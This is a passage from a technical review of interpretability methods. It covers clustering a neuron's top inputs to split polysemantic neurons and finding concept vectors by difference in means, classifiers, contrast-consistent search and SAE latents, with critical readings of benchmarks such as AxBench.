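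A BSF therefore requires choosing the size of the blocks, as well as their number and how many can be active. Its output is also harder to label, since each block needs a description of how the concept varies as well as a name. There is little evidence so far on how well BSFs work for language models, and Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would not suit language if applied directly. If a concept in a language model seems to need several dimensions, an MFA is the better-tested option. If the concept is already known, as with weekdays, it is simpler to collect examples of it and run PCA on those.

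## Splitting one polysemantic neuron into several vectors

The methods so far decompose a whole layer at once. Someone who wants to understand a single puzzling neuron can do much less work. They can collect the inputs that activate it strongly, sort them into groups and calculate one vector per group. The number of groups matters in the same way as the width of a dictionary.

### Clustering the top images

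O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, apply this idea to image classifiers. In a convolutional network, each channel of a layer produces a small map of how strongly it responds at each position in the image. They average each map to get one number per channel, and treat each channel as a neuron. Their procedure has six steps:

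1. Take the 100 images that activate the chosen neuron most strongly.
2. Measure the Euclidean distance between every pair of these images, using their activations across the whole layer.
3. Start with each image in its own cluster and repeatedly merge the two closest clusters. Stop when the closest two are further apart than a chosen threshold, and count the clusters that remain.
4. Run k-means on the same images with that number of clusters.
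5. Remove images that are unlike the rest of their cluster, and drop any cluster with fewer than five images.
6. Average the activations in each remaining cluster and rescale the result to length 1.

The distances have to cover the whole layer because the chosen neuron responds strongly to all of its top images, so any difference between apples and footballers must show up in other neurons. K-means assigns the images a second time because it gives each cluster a centre, which makes outliers easy to find.

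O'Mahony and colleagues tested the procedure on Inception V3's Mixed_7b, a late layer with 2,048 channels. They used 130 images from each ImageNet class and a threshold of 15.

| Neuron | Images that activate it most | Vectors found |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Apples, sports, a few net-like patterns | 2 |
| 5 | Peacocks, vans | 2 |
| 1 | Underwater scenes, scuba divers | 2 |
| 16 | Elliptical shapes | 1 |
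| 13 | Dark backgrounds | 1 |

Neuron 35 first gave three clusters, for apples, sports and nets. The nets cluster had only three images, so it was dropped under the five-image rule. Removing outliers and small clusters left only 52 of the neuron's 100 images, so the two remaining vectors summarise about half of the images that activate the neuron most. The other half may contain further concepts.

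### What the threshold does

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and the first one fires for both apples and sports. An apple picture has the activation (5, 4, 0) and a sports picture has (5, 0, 4). The distance between them is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7. With a threshold of 5, the procedure returns two vectors, one along each activation. With a threshold of 6, it merges the pictures and returns one vector along their average, (5, 2, 2), which represents neither concept. (This ignores the rule that drops small clusters.)

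With more images, whether two clusters merge depends on how many images they contain as well as how far apart they are. O'Mahony and colleagues use *Ward linkage*, in which each merger is the one that adds least to the variance within clusters. In its usual form, the merging distance between clusters of p and q images is √(2pq/(p + q)) times the distance between their centres. With 50 apple pictures and 50 sports pictures at the points above, this is 40. With 97 apple pictures and 3 sports pictures, it is only 13.6, so a threshold of 15 would merge them. A rare concept therefore merges with a common one more easily than a second common concept would. The threshold also needs adjusting if the number of images changes, because 500 pictures of each kind would have a merging distance of about 126.

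Checking how the number of clusters changes with the threshold is safer than relying on one setting. Neuron 35 has two clusters, apples and sports, at any threshold between about 16 and 28. Neuron 1 has two only between about 14 and 17, and above 17 its underwater scenes and scuba divers merge into one concept. The split in neuron 35 is therefore much clearer. Neuron 1 may have no correct number of clusters, since images of scuba divers usually also show underwater scenes. O'Mahony and colleagues suggest that concepts like these may vary continuously across activation space.

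Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, replace the threshold with the *silhouette score*. If *a* is an image patch's average distance to the rest of its cluster and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, the patch's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*. The score approaches 1 when clusters are tight and far apart. They try two to five clusters and keep the number with the highest average score.

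This method returns a single cluster only if every score is zero or below, so it needs a separate test of whether the split is real. Gupta and Kumar compare the score with scores from randomly rotated copies of the data. But rotation doesn't change distances, so the copies have the same clusters as the original, and any difference in score comes from the random starting points of k-means. Shuffling each coordinate separately across the patches, as in the test for principal components, would be a better baseline.

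### Cosine similarity between the vectors

The vectors for apples and sports in the three-neuron example have a cosine similarity of 25/41, or 0.61, which makes the concepts look fairly similar. Most of this similarity comes from the first neuron, which is high for both because we chose the images that way. If we subtract the average of the two vectors, (5, 2, 2), from each, we get (0, 2, −2) and (0, −2, 2), which have a cosine similarity of −1.

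Neither number measures how related the concepts are. Any two different points become opposites when we subtract their midpoint. Without subtraction, the similarity can't be negative in a layer whose activations are never negative. Subtracting the average activation over the whole dataset is more informative. If that average were (1, 1, 1), the similarity would be 0.38.

Subtracting the midpoint also affects detection and steering. Without subtraction, the "apple" vector gives 6.4 on the apple picture and 3.9 on the sports picture, so it is a poor apple detector unless the cut-off is high. Steering with it would also raise the first neuron, which later layers may use as evidence of sports. Subtracting the midpoint removes that neuron from the vector, but the result represents the difference between apples and sports rather than apples alone.

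### How good the evidence is

O'Mahony and colleagues asked eight people, three of them domain experts, to judge the concepts. In four questions, participants saw four images that strongly activated one vector and an intruder from another vector, and they always identified the intruder. In another four, they were asked whether a label described a set of images, and they agreed that it did 97% of the time. The only objection came from an expert who preferred "sinusoidal" to "curvy". The concepts came from the first eight neurons in the layer rather than a hand-picked selection, which strengthens the test.

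But the test was small, and participants didn't judge groups from any other method as a baseline. An apple would stand out among sports pictures whichever method produced the groups. The test shows that people can recognise the groups, but not that the network treats them as separate features.

O'Mahony and colleagues also found that the images in a cluster had much larger projections onto their concept vector than onto the axis of neuron 35, and much higher cosine similarities with the concept vector than with that axis. This is weaker evidence for the vectors than it looks, because we should expect the same from almost any cluster. The average projection of a cluster's activations onto a vector of length 1 is the dot product of that vector with the cluster's mean, which is largest when the vector points along the mean. The concept vector is defined as that direction, so no single neuron's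 axis can give a larger average projection. A similar result is very likely for cosine similarity.

In the three-neuron example, the apple picture has a cosine similarity of 1 with its own vector and 0.78 with the first neuron's axis. But the blend (5, 2, 2) also has a higher similarity than the neuron's axis, 0.90 with both the apple and the sports picture, even though it doesn't separate the two concepts. A better test would check whether the "apple" vector gives higher readings for new images of apples than for new images of sports.

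*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of the problem. One comparison used the centres of activation clusters as concept vectors for DINOv2, a vision model. These vectors scored higher than the paper's own method, also called DUNE, on a test of whether a vector's top images have similar activations. The advantage disappeared on tests that didn't use the same activation space. DUNE did better when vision-language models judged which groups of images were more coherent, and much better when descriptions of the concepts were used to predict how strongly new images would activate them.

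The most persuasive result in the 2023 paper comes from *feature visualisation*, which adjusts an artificial image until it activates a neuron or vector as strongly as possible. The image for neuron 35 was uninterpretable. The image for the "apple" vector contained round shapes with a hollow where the stalk would be, and the image for the "sports" vector contained large green areas like playing fields. This tests the vectors on images that weren't in the clusters, but only for one neuron.

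### Starting from singular vectors

In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) apply the clustering procedure to the singular vectors of a layer's activations instead of to a neuron. These vectors are the directions that uncentred PCA returns. Variance is a poor guide to what the network uses, so they rank the vectors for each class by how much more they affect the prediction of that class than of others. To do this, they multiply the activations by the gradients of the network's output, measure the result along each singular vector and compare the class's average with that of the other classes.

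The top singular vector for the class "police van" in Inception V3 responded to tyres and police markings, but also to dogs. Clustering the images with the highest scores split it into one vector for the police logo and another for dog fur. Another singular vector split into three, for babies, teddy bears and necklaces. The singular vectors are perpendicular, but the vectors from the clustering generally aren't, so the method can represent overlapping features.

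When Graziani and colleagues clustered the images for every singular vector and every neuron in Mixed_7b, most singular vectors gave one cluster, while many neurons gave two or more. They conclude that singular vectors are a better starting point. That seems plausible, but they clustered only the images with the highest scores. A fair comparison would also include the images with the lowest scores, because a singular vector can represent a different concept at each end. In the earlier example of two features that never occur together, PC1 is the difference between them. The images at its positive end would all contain the first feature, so clustering only those images would make PC1 appear to represent a single concept.

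They also tested whether the network depends on these directions. To remove a concept, they set to zero the weights that correspond to the largest entries in its vector. For the top concept of the class "lionfish", this was 204 of 2,048 weights. They removed up to five concepts per class.

| | Training images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.920 | 0.762 |
| Five concepts removed | 0.785 | 0.676 |
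| Random weights removed | 0.89 | 0.734 |

Removing the concepts reduced accuracy on training images by 13.5 percentage points, compared with 3 for removing random weights. This is good evidence that the chosen directions involve neurons the network relies on. But Graziani and colleagues had selected the directions for their effect on the output, so random weights are a weak baseline. Zeroing a weight also removes everything its neuron contributes, including unrelated concepts. The test doesn't compare the vectors before and after clustering, so it can't show whether splitting them helped.

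Their human test was larger. Thirty participants answered ten intruder questions with 88% accuracy. They saw only the part of each image that activated the concept, which makes the task harder than judging whole pictures.

### Grouping images by what feeds the neuron

An activation describes everything in an image, including things unrelated to why the chosen neuron fired. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) therefore groups the neuron's top 100 images by how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to the chosen neuron's activation. The contribution is the earlier neuron's activation times the gradient of the chosen neuron's activation with respect to it. If the chosen neuron only adds up its weighted inputs, this is each input times its weight.

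For example, suppose the previous layer has neurons for apple, pitch and sky. The chosen neuron has weights (1, 1, 0) on them, so it responds to apple and pitch but not to sky. Its layer also contains a neuron that copies "pitch" and one that copies "sky".

| Picture | Previous layer | Layer with the chosen neuron | Contributions to the chosen neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple indoors | (5, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 0) |
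| Apple under an open sky | (5, 0, 8) | (5, 0, 8) | (5, 0, 0) |
| Pitch under an open sky | (0, 5, 8) | (5, 5, 8) | (0, 5, 0) |

The outdoor apple's activations are 8 away from the indoor apple's but only 5 from the pitch's, so clustering the activations would group the two outdoor pictures. The two apples have identical contributions, which differ from the pitch's.

Dreyer and colleagues found the same problem in ResNet image classifiers. One neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, but its top images had dissimilar activations because some contained aeroplanes and others boats. To compare grouping by activations with grouping by contributions, they cropped each image to the part the neuron responded to and measured similarity with CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions. Grouping by contributions gave tighter and better-separated clusters in all three networks they tested,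 for each number of clusters from two to five.

Contributions can also produce misleading clusters. For a few neurons, the images from one class (such as lacewings) had such similar contributions that they formed one cluster and everything else went into the other. CLIP is also an imperfect measure of what the network represents. One neuron seemed to detect triangles, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separated the dogs from the windmills, although the network may represent the triangles as one feature. The method also depends on different concepts reaching the neuron by different routes. If an earlier neuron already responds to both apples and pitches, the contributions may look the same for both.

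PURE sorts inputs but doesn't change the network or return a vector in the neuron's own layer. It can classify a new image by finding the nearest cluster of contributions, which is enough to identify why the neuron fired.

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) split the channel itself by rewriting the network's weights. They look for channels that matter to at least two classes and compare the average contributions for each class. They treat a channel as polysemantic if these contributions have a cosine similarity below 0.5. For example, channel 1660 of a ResNet-50 matters to both "digital clock" and "cauliflower", with a similarity of 0.47.

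They then sort the channel's incoming weights into those that mainly serve the first concept (W₁), those that mainly serve the second (W₂) and the rest (W₀). One new channel receives W₁ and W₀, and another receives W₂ and W₀. This counts W₀ twice, so a third channel carries W₀ alone and the network subtracts it:

(W₁ + W₀) + (W₂ + W₀) − W₀ = W₁ + W₂ + W₀

The new channels add up to the original channel, so the network's predictions don't change. The table below gives the new channels' average activation on validation images, as a percentage of the original channel's.

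| Images | First new channel | Second new channel | Third channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First concept | 114 | −9 | 0 |
| Second concept | −21 | 125 | 0 |

Clustering activations can show that a neuron's top images fall into groups, but not which connections produce each group. Each new channel made by splitting the neuron is a working part of the network, so one can visualise it, switch it off or follow its effect on later layers. For channel 1660, feature visualisation gave one image with clock parts and another with cauliflower patterns, although some cauliflower was faintly visible in the clock image.

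The method needs class labels and splits a channel between only two concepts at a time. It would miss a channel that responds to two unrelated things within one class.

DUNE removes both restrictions. It clusters the contributions with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups, leaves out ambiguous points and determines the number of clusters automatically. It then divides the neuron's incoming weights between the clusters. A weight that clearly matters more to some clusters goes only to those, and every other weight is split equally between the clusters. The parts always add up to the original neuron. In the example with apples and pitches, the weights (1, 1, 0) are split into (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0).

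On DINOv2, Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with several kinds of SAE. They measured how well a single concept predicted each unit's activation on new images. The correlation was 10.5% for the original neurons, 34.1% for DUNE and 33.0% for the best SAE. Dividing the weights at random did much worse than DUNE, so having more units doesn't by itself explain the improvement. DUNE's results were less consistent on small language models, where some SAEs did better than it on several tests.

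DUNE's parts can be negative and are rarely zero, so they don't give a sparse code. DUNE also splits each neuron separately, so the same concept can appear in many neurons. This repetition makes DUNE better suited to explaining individual neurons than to listing a layer's concepts.

Splitting weights and clustering activations also produce different kinds of vector. A set of split weights is a vector for reading the previous layer. Its output still feeds into the same neuron, so it can't give a new direction in that neuron's layer. The cluster mean does give one, so it is the natural choice for comparing concepts across neurons or steering the network.

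### Concepts below the top activations

All these methods can find only concepts that appear in their starting inputs. The 100 images in O'Mahony and colleagues' experiment are about 0.08% of their dataset. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which labels neurons automatically, found that its labels fitted images from the top 0.1% of activations quite well, but images from the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different concepts. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), one neuron responds to snow at its highest activations and to dogs at lower ones. Clustering only its top images would find snow but miss dogs.

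La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and found the combination of labelled concepts that best matched each range. One neuron's ranges matched windmills, closets and amusement parks. Of the 128 neurons they inspected, about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, compared with 31% in earlier work that looked only at the highest activations. They warn that these judgements are subjective.

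A neuron's weakest activations may reveal little about what it has learned. In the network studied, 93% of the labels for the lowest activation range were generic ones such as "black or blue or grey", and an untrained network produced labels of the same kind.

The same issue arises in language models. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that most of the polysemantic neurons it examined respond to different concepts with different average strengths, and that the activation ranges for these concepts overlap only partly. Taking only the texts that activate a neuron most strongly would then favour the concept with the highest average. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) takes texts at a series of high activation percentiles, uses a separate model to convert each text into a vector representing its meaning, and clusters the vectors. *NeuronScope* (2026) also clusters texts by meaning,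 using HDBSCAN. Clustering by meaning is convenient, but it groups texts by how similar their vectors are in the other model, much as CLIP does with windmills and dogs.

A reasonable compromise is to take equal numbers of inputs from several activation ranges, such as the top 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and cluster their contributions to the neuron. Running the same procedure on an untrained copy of the network gives a baseline. Once the trained network's groups look no more coherent than the untrained copy's, lower activations are unlikely to add anything.

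## Finding the vector for one named concept

Someone with a concept in mind, such as politeness or truth, can collect examples with and without it and look for the direction that separates the network's activations on the two groups. This takes far less compute than training a dictionary, and it produces a single vector, so there is no need to choose the number of vectors. Collecting the examples is the hard part, because any other difference between the two groups can end up in the vector.

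### The difference in means

The simplest method averages the activations of each group and subtracts one average from the other:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average activation of the examples with the concept and μ₋ is the average of those without it. All the activations should come from the same layer and the same position in the text, such as the last token. To use v as a detector, we also need a cut-off for an activation's dot product with v, such as the midpoint between the two groups' averages.

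Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first averages 1 on polite texts and −1 on impolite ones, with a variance of 0.25 within each group. The second tracks text length, and averages 0 in both groups with a variance of 9. The difference in means is (2, 0), which points along politeness. PCA on the same activations returns length as PC1, because the variance along politeness is 1.25 (0.25 within the groups plus 1 from the gap between them), which is less than 9.

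In a finite sample, the difference in means contains some random error. With n texts in each group, the typical error in its second coordinate is √(18/n). This is 0.6 for 50 texts, which tilts the vector by about 17°, and 0.15 for 800 texts, which tilts it by about 4°.

More examples don't help if polite texts are longer on average. If the second neuron averages 1 on polite texts and −1 on impolite ones, the difference in means is (2, 2), which is 45° away from the politeness direction however many texts we collect.

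### Contrasting pairs

The best remedy is to write pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, such as polite and rude versions of the same request, of about the same length. The average difference within pairs equals the difference in means, so the formula stays the same. But whatever the two texts share cancels out, so fewer examples are needed.

Pairs that differ in only one way are hard to write. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, give the example of "king" and "queen", which differ in gender, first letter and rank in a pack of cards. A varied set of pairs helps because the accidental differences point in different directions and partly cancel.

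Nguyen and Leng also rescale the differences to length 1 before adding them, which limits the influence of any one pair. Suppose that nine pairs have the difference (1, 0) and a badly written tenth has (0, 20). The plain sum is (9, 20), which is 66° from the other nine differences. After rescaling, the sum is (9, 1), which is 6° from them.

Another common approach is to run PCA on the differences and keep PC1. The politeness example shows two ways this can go wrong. If the pairs don't match in length, the differences vary far more in length than in politeness, so PC1 mostly picks up length. Even with matched pairs, centring the differences subtracts their average, which is the concept itself. The table assumes that matching leaves a variance of 2 in the length differences. Uncentred PCA ranks directions by the variance plus the square of the mean.

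| PCA applied to | Politeness | Length | PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single texts, centred | 1.25 | 9 | Length |
| Differences, unmatched pairs, not centred | 4.5 | 18 | Length |
| Differences, matched pairs, not centred | 4.5 | 2 | Politeness |
| Differences, matched pairs, centred | 0.5 | 2 | Length |

The difference in means points along the politeness direction in all four cases, apart from sampling error. If we know which member of each pair has the concept, we have little reason to prefer PCA. PCA is more useful when we don't know, or when the concept needs several dimensions.

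### Linear classifiers

A third option is to train a linear classifier to distinguish the two groups and use its weights as the vector. Researchers call this a *concept activation vector* (CAV), a name from a 2018 method for explaining image classifiers. Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, label each example t = 1 if it has the concept and t = −1 if not, and choose w and b to minimise

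Σ max(0, 1 − t(wᵀa + b)) + λ‖w‖²

where a is the example's activation. The first term is zero for an example that lies on the correct side of the boundary with some room to spare. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the examples with the concept.

A classifier accounts for noise as well as averages. Suppose some of the length signal leaks into the first neuron, which rises by 0.3 for every unit of the second. The difference in means is still (2, 0), but a detector that uses it is only 83% accurate (assuming Gaussian noise), because longer texts score as more polite. The best linear classifier, with weights (1, −0.3), uses the second neuron to subtract the leak and is 98% accurate.

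The −0.3 weight helps the classifier detect politeness but makes the vector worse for steering. Adding (1, −0.3) to an activation makes later layers process the text as if it were shorter as well as more polite. If the leak were 2 instead of 0.3, the weights would be (1, −2). The classifier would be just as accurate, but most of the vector would have nothing to do with politeness.

Evidence from real models fits this. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression and linear support vector machines detected true statements most accurately, although the difference in means was also reasonably accurate. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), the difference in means and logistic regression were about equally accurate as classifiers, but the difference in means was more effective at changing how a model treated true and false statements in seven of eight conditions.

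In a post for SaferAI, Fabien optimised the vector for its effect on the model's output. He took pairs of sentences that differed only in gender, such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is", and swapped the part of their activations that lay along a candidate direction. He used gradient descent to find the direction for which the swap best reproduced the other sentence's output. In GPT-J, this worked far better than using a classifier's weights. He later added that it worked much less well on ordinary web text with swapped names and pronouns, where the difference in means still did reasonably well.

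Classifiers also need more data. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, a linear classifier can almost always separate 500 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. A larger λ reduces this overfitting. As λ grows, the weights shrink and w turns towards the difference in means. It reaches that direction once every example contributes to the loss, provided that the groups have equal weight.

Labroo and colleagues used concept activation vectors (CAVs) to check whether two systems that grade spoken English represent a speaker's gender or first language. Only one of the four layers they studied allowed a classifier to recover every attribute, which they explain by what the layer represents. Some of this success may be overfitting, because the layer had 2,048 dimensions, there were only 1,657 speakers, and they measured accuracy on the speakers used for training.

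### Contrast pairs without labels

In 2022, some researchers hoped to find a model's representation of truth without telling the method which statements were true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS). It turns each question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No". It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations and does the same for "No", so that the answer word itself doesn't separate them. A linear function followed by a logistic curve gives each statement a probability of being true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No". Gradient descent minimises the average of

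(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. Without the second term, a probability of 0.5 for every statement would give a loss of zero. With p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

The PCA counterpart takes the differences between the adjusted "Yes" and "No" activations and keeps PC1. Subtracting the average difference (centring) does not remove the truth signal, because the true answer is sometimes "Yes" and sometimes "No", so truth appears in the differences with both signs. Neither method determines which end of its direction means "true", so one still needs a few labels or another source of information.

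*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that arbitrary features, not just truth, satisfy these conditions. For any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it ends with a particular irrelevant word, the loss is zero for every pair if p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 for questions with that property, and p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1 for the rest. A linear function can only produce these values if the activations contain the right combination of the property and the answer, but the loss doesn't favour truth over other combinations that they do contain.

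In the same paper's experiments, unsupervised methods returned whichever feature was most prominent, which was not necessarily what the model knew. PCA returns length instead of politeness for the same reason. Later work on truth has mostly gone back to labelled statements. Labels specify which contrast we want, but the resulting vector can still represent something that is correlated with the label. *The Geometry of Truth*, for example, used simple, uncontroversial statements, and acknowledges that its vectors might represent "commonly believed" rather than "true".

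### Building the vector from SAE latents

None of these vectors is sparse. The difference in means usually involves every neuron, and you can't tell from its entries whether it represents length as well as politeness. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same layer can break the vector into parts that people can interpret.

The sparsest option uses a single latent. We compute the code for every example, score each latent by how well its coefficient separates the groups, and take the dictionary vector of the highest-scoring latent. Some concepts need several latents because of the splitting and absorption described earlier. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts, tries nine thresholds for each latent and keeps the 16 latents that best separate the groups.

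We can also learn a sparse combination of latents by training a classifier on the codes instead of the activations, with an L1 penalty that makes most weights zero. To get a vector in activation space, we multiply each remaining latent's dictionary vector by its weight and add the results. If a "politeness" vector combined latents for thanks, greetings and long sentences, we could drop the one for long sentences.

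Labroo and colleagues tested a version of this without the L1 penalty. Their classifiers separated the concepts more easily in the SAE's codes than in the activations, although having more dimensions makes separation easier anyway. But the resulting vectors were less closely related to the grades. In a layer with 20 dimensions, the ordinary vector for "Dutch speaker" had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 with the direction that raises the predicted grade, compared with 0.08 for the vector from the SAE. In the layer with 2,048 dimensions, the similarity was 0.04 for both. Labroo and colleagues explain that training an SAE does not require it to preserve the directions that matter for the grade. Another cause may be that the classifier's weights are suited to reading the codes, but the calculation uses them as amounts to write.

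A less drastic approach keeps the dense vector and uses the SAE to reduce its noise. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, call their version SDCV. It scores each latent by

|average with the concept − average without it| / (sum of the variances in the two groups)

and multiplies the coefficients of the k highest-scoring latents by a factor m, between 10 and 100. It then reconstructs the activations, adds back the SAE's original reconstruction error, and calculates the difference in means or trains a classifier as usual.

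For the difference in means, these steps amount to a simple formula. If gⱼ is the difference between latent j's average coefficients in the two groups and dⱼ is its dictionary vector, the new vector is

v + (m − 1) × (the sum of gⱼdⱼ over the k selected latents)

SDCV keeps the original vector and adds a combination of the selected dictionary vectors to it. With m = 100, the combination will usually make up most of the sum.

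Zhao and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B and measured how many percentage points more of its outputs showed the desired behaviour than without steering.

| Concept | Classifier | With SDCV | Difference in means | With SDCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 10 | 22 | 18 | 24 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 6 | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Short-sighted rewards | 14 | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| Amazon reviews | 18 | 22 | 38 | 44 |
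| Political speech | 12 | 22 | 20 | 36 |
| Twitter sentiment | −2 | 8 | −2 | 2 |

SDCV beat the ordinary vectors in all twelve comparisons. But each test used only 50 prompts, so one prompt is worth 2 points, and seven of the twelve gains are 6 points or less. Zhao and colleagues also tried 35 combinations of k and m, settings the ordinary vectors don't have, so some of the smaller gains may come from this extra tuning. They tried values of k up to 50,000, and a vector built from that many latents is no easier to interpret than a dense one.

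### AxBench

The best-known comparison of these methods is *AxBench* (2025). It used two instruction-following models, Gemma-2-2B at layers 10 and 20 and Gemma-2-9B at layers 20 and 31, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of latents in the public Gemma Scope SAEs, so each concept had an SAE latent that was supposed to represent it. A language model wrote the examples with and without each concept.

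In the detection test, each method had to distinguish new texts with the concept from texts without it. The score is the AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing. In the steering test, the model followed ordinary instructions while the method pushed it towards the concept. Another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, fluency and how well it followed the instruction. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. The table shows scores averaged over the four layers.

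| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA on random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA fine-tunes the model by adding small trainable matrices to its weights. ReFT-r1, which *AxBench* introduced, trains one vector per concept for both detection and steering.

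The linear classifier and the difference in means were equally good at detection, but the classifier was the worst method for steering, as the leak example would lead us to expect. Detection was fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

The poor results for PCA are weak evidence about how well it works on contrasting pairs. The plain version took only the activations of examples with the concept and centred them, which removes the contrast before PCA starts. In the politeness example, this version would find length instead of politeness. The other version paired the examples at random without using the labels.

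Using labelled examples instead of automatic descriptions to choose the SAE latent raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the descriptions were often poor guides to which latent detects a concept. But it didn't improve steering. A latent that responds to a concept in the input may do little to produce it in the output.

The steering score also depended on the layer. In Gemma-2-9B, the difference in means scored 0.322 at layer 20 but only 0.158 at layer 31, so it makes sense to compare a few layers before comparing methods.

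### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that *AxBench* had used the wrong latents. They first list the 20 tokens that a latent's dictionary vector would favour if it went straight to the model's output. They then amplify the latent while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked of those tokens. The latent's *output score* is the increase in

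(1 − the token's rank / the size of the vocabulary) × the token's probability

The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also on the list.

A latent in layer 8 of one Gemma model fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it by the right amount produced fluent sentences about hair. Latents rarely scored highly on both. High input scores were typical of early layers, while high output scores were typical of late ones.

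Arad and colleagues then repeated the *AxBench* steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents above a minimum output score.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE in *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means in *AxBench* | 0.322 | 0.158 |
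| LoRA in *AxBench* | 0.602 | 0.580 |

They describe this as an almost threefold improvement, but their unfiltered results were already much higher than those in *AxBench*, perhaps because they used different instructions or because the judging model's ratings vary. Compared with their own unfiltered results, the strictest filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered averages also appear to leave out every concept whose latent failed the test, while the other methods were scored on all of them. The output score therefore helps to predict which latents will steer well, but it doesn't provide a vector for a concept whose latent fails.

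Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled the latents instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for latents that fired on a large share of the words in posts with that tag but on few words in other posts. They discarded latents with very low output scores and kept the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag.

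At several of the sites, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though less well than prompting. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, which suggests that the latents' performance was mostly due to accurate labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that SAEs with few active latents (a low L0) weren't much better for steering than those with more. They report that *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) had found that the link between interpretability and steering was strongest in low-L0 SAEs.

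However, the LoRA score was measured on other concepts, many of them harder to describe than a one-word tag. Prompting also improved with the new labels. Because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, their result shows that an SAE has good steering vectors for some concepts, but not necessarily for any given one.

The newest comparison is less favourable to the output score. *From Input to Output* (2026) uses an AI agent to describe what activates a latent and what the latent does to the output, and a language model then judges whether the latent will be useful for steering. The test used 500 concepts from *AxBench* and layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and measured the average steering score at every level of strictness, from keeping all the latents to keeping very few. Overall, the new filter scored 23.2% higher than no filter and 30.5% higher than filtering by output score, which implies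 that filtering by output score was about 6% worse than not filtering.

The unfiltered score was 0.140, so a 23.2% improvement raises it to about 0.17. The difference in means scored 0.178 at the same layer in *AxBench*, with no concepts left out. So for an arbitrary concept with labelled examples, an SAE latent is still hard to justify on steering performance alone.

### Matching the method to the examples

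| Examples available | For detection | For steering |
|---|---|---|
| A few dozen clean pairs | Difference in means | Difference in means |
| Thousands of varied examples | Linear classifier | Difference in means |
| Groups that also differ in a second way | Classifier, after balancing the groups | Difference in means, after matching the pairs |
| Pairs without labels | PCA on the differences, then a few labels | The same, with more caution |

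The number of examples needed depends on the size of the layer and on how noisy the examples are. A classifier needs either several times as many examples as the layer has neurons or a strong penalty on its weights, and one should measure its accuracy on new examples. The difference in means can work with far fewer examples if the pairs match well. To check whether there are enough, one can split the examples in half and calculate a vector from each half. If the cosine similarity between the two vectors is low, there are too few examples.

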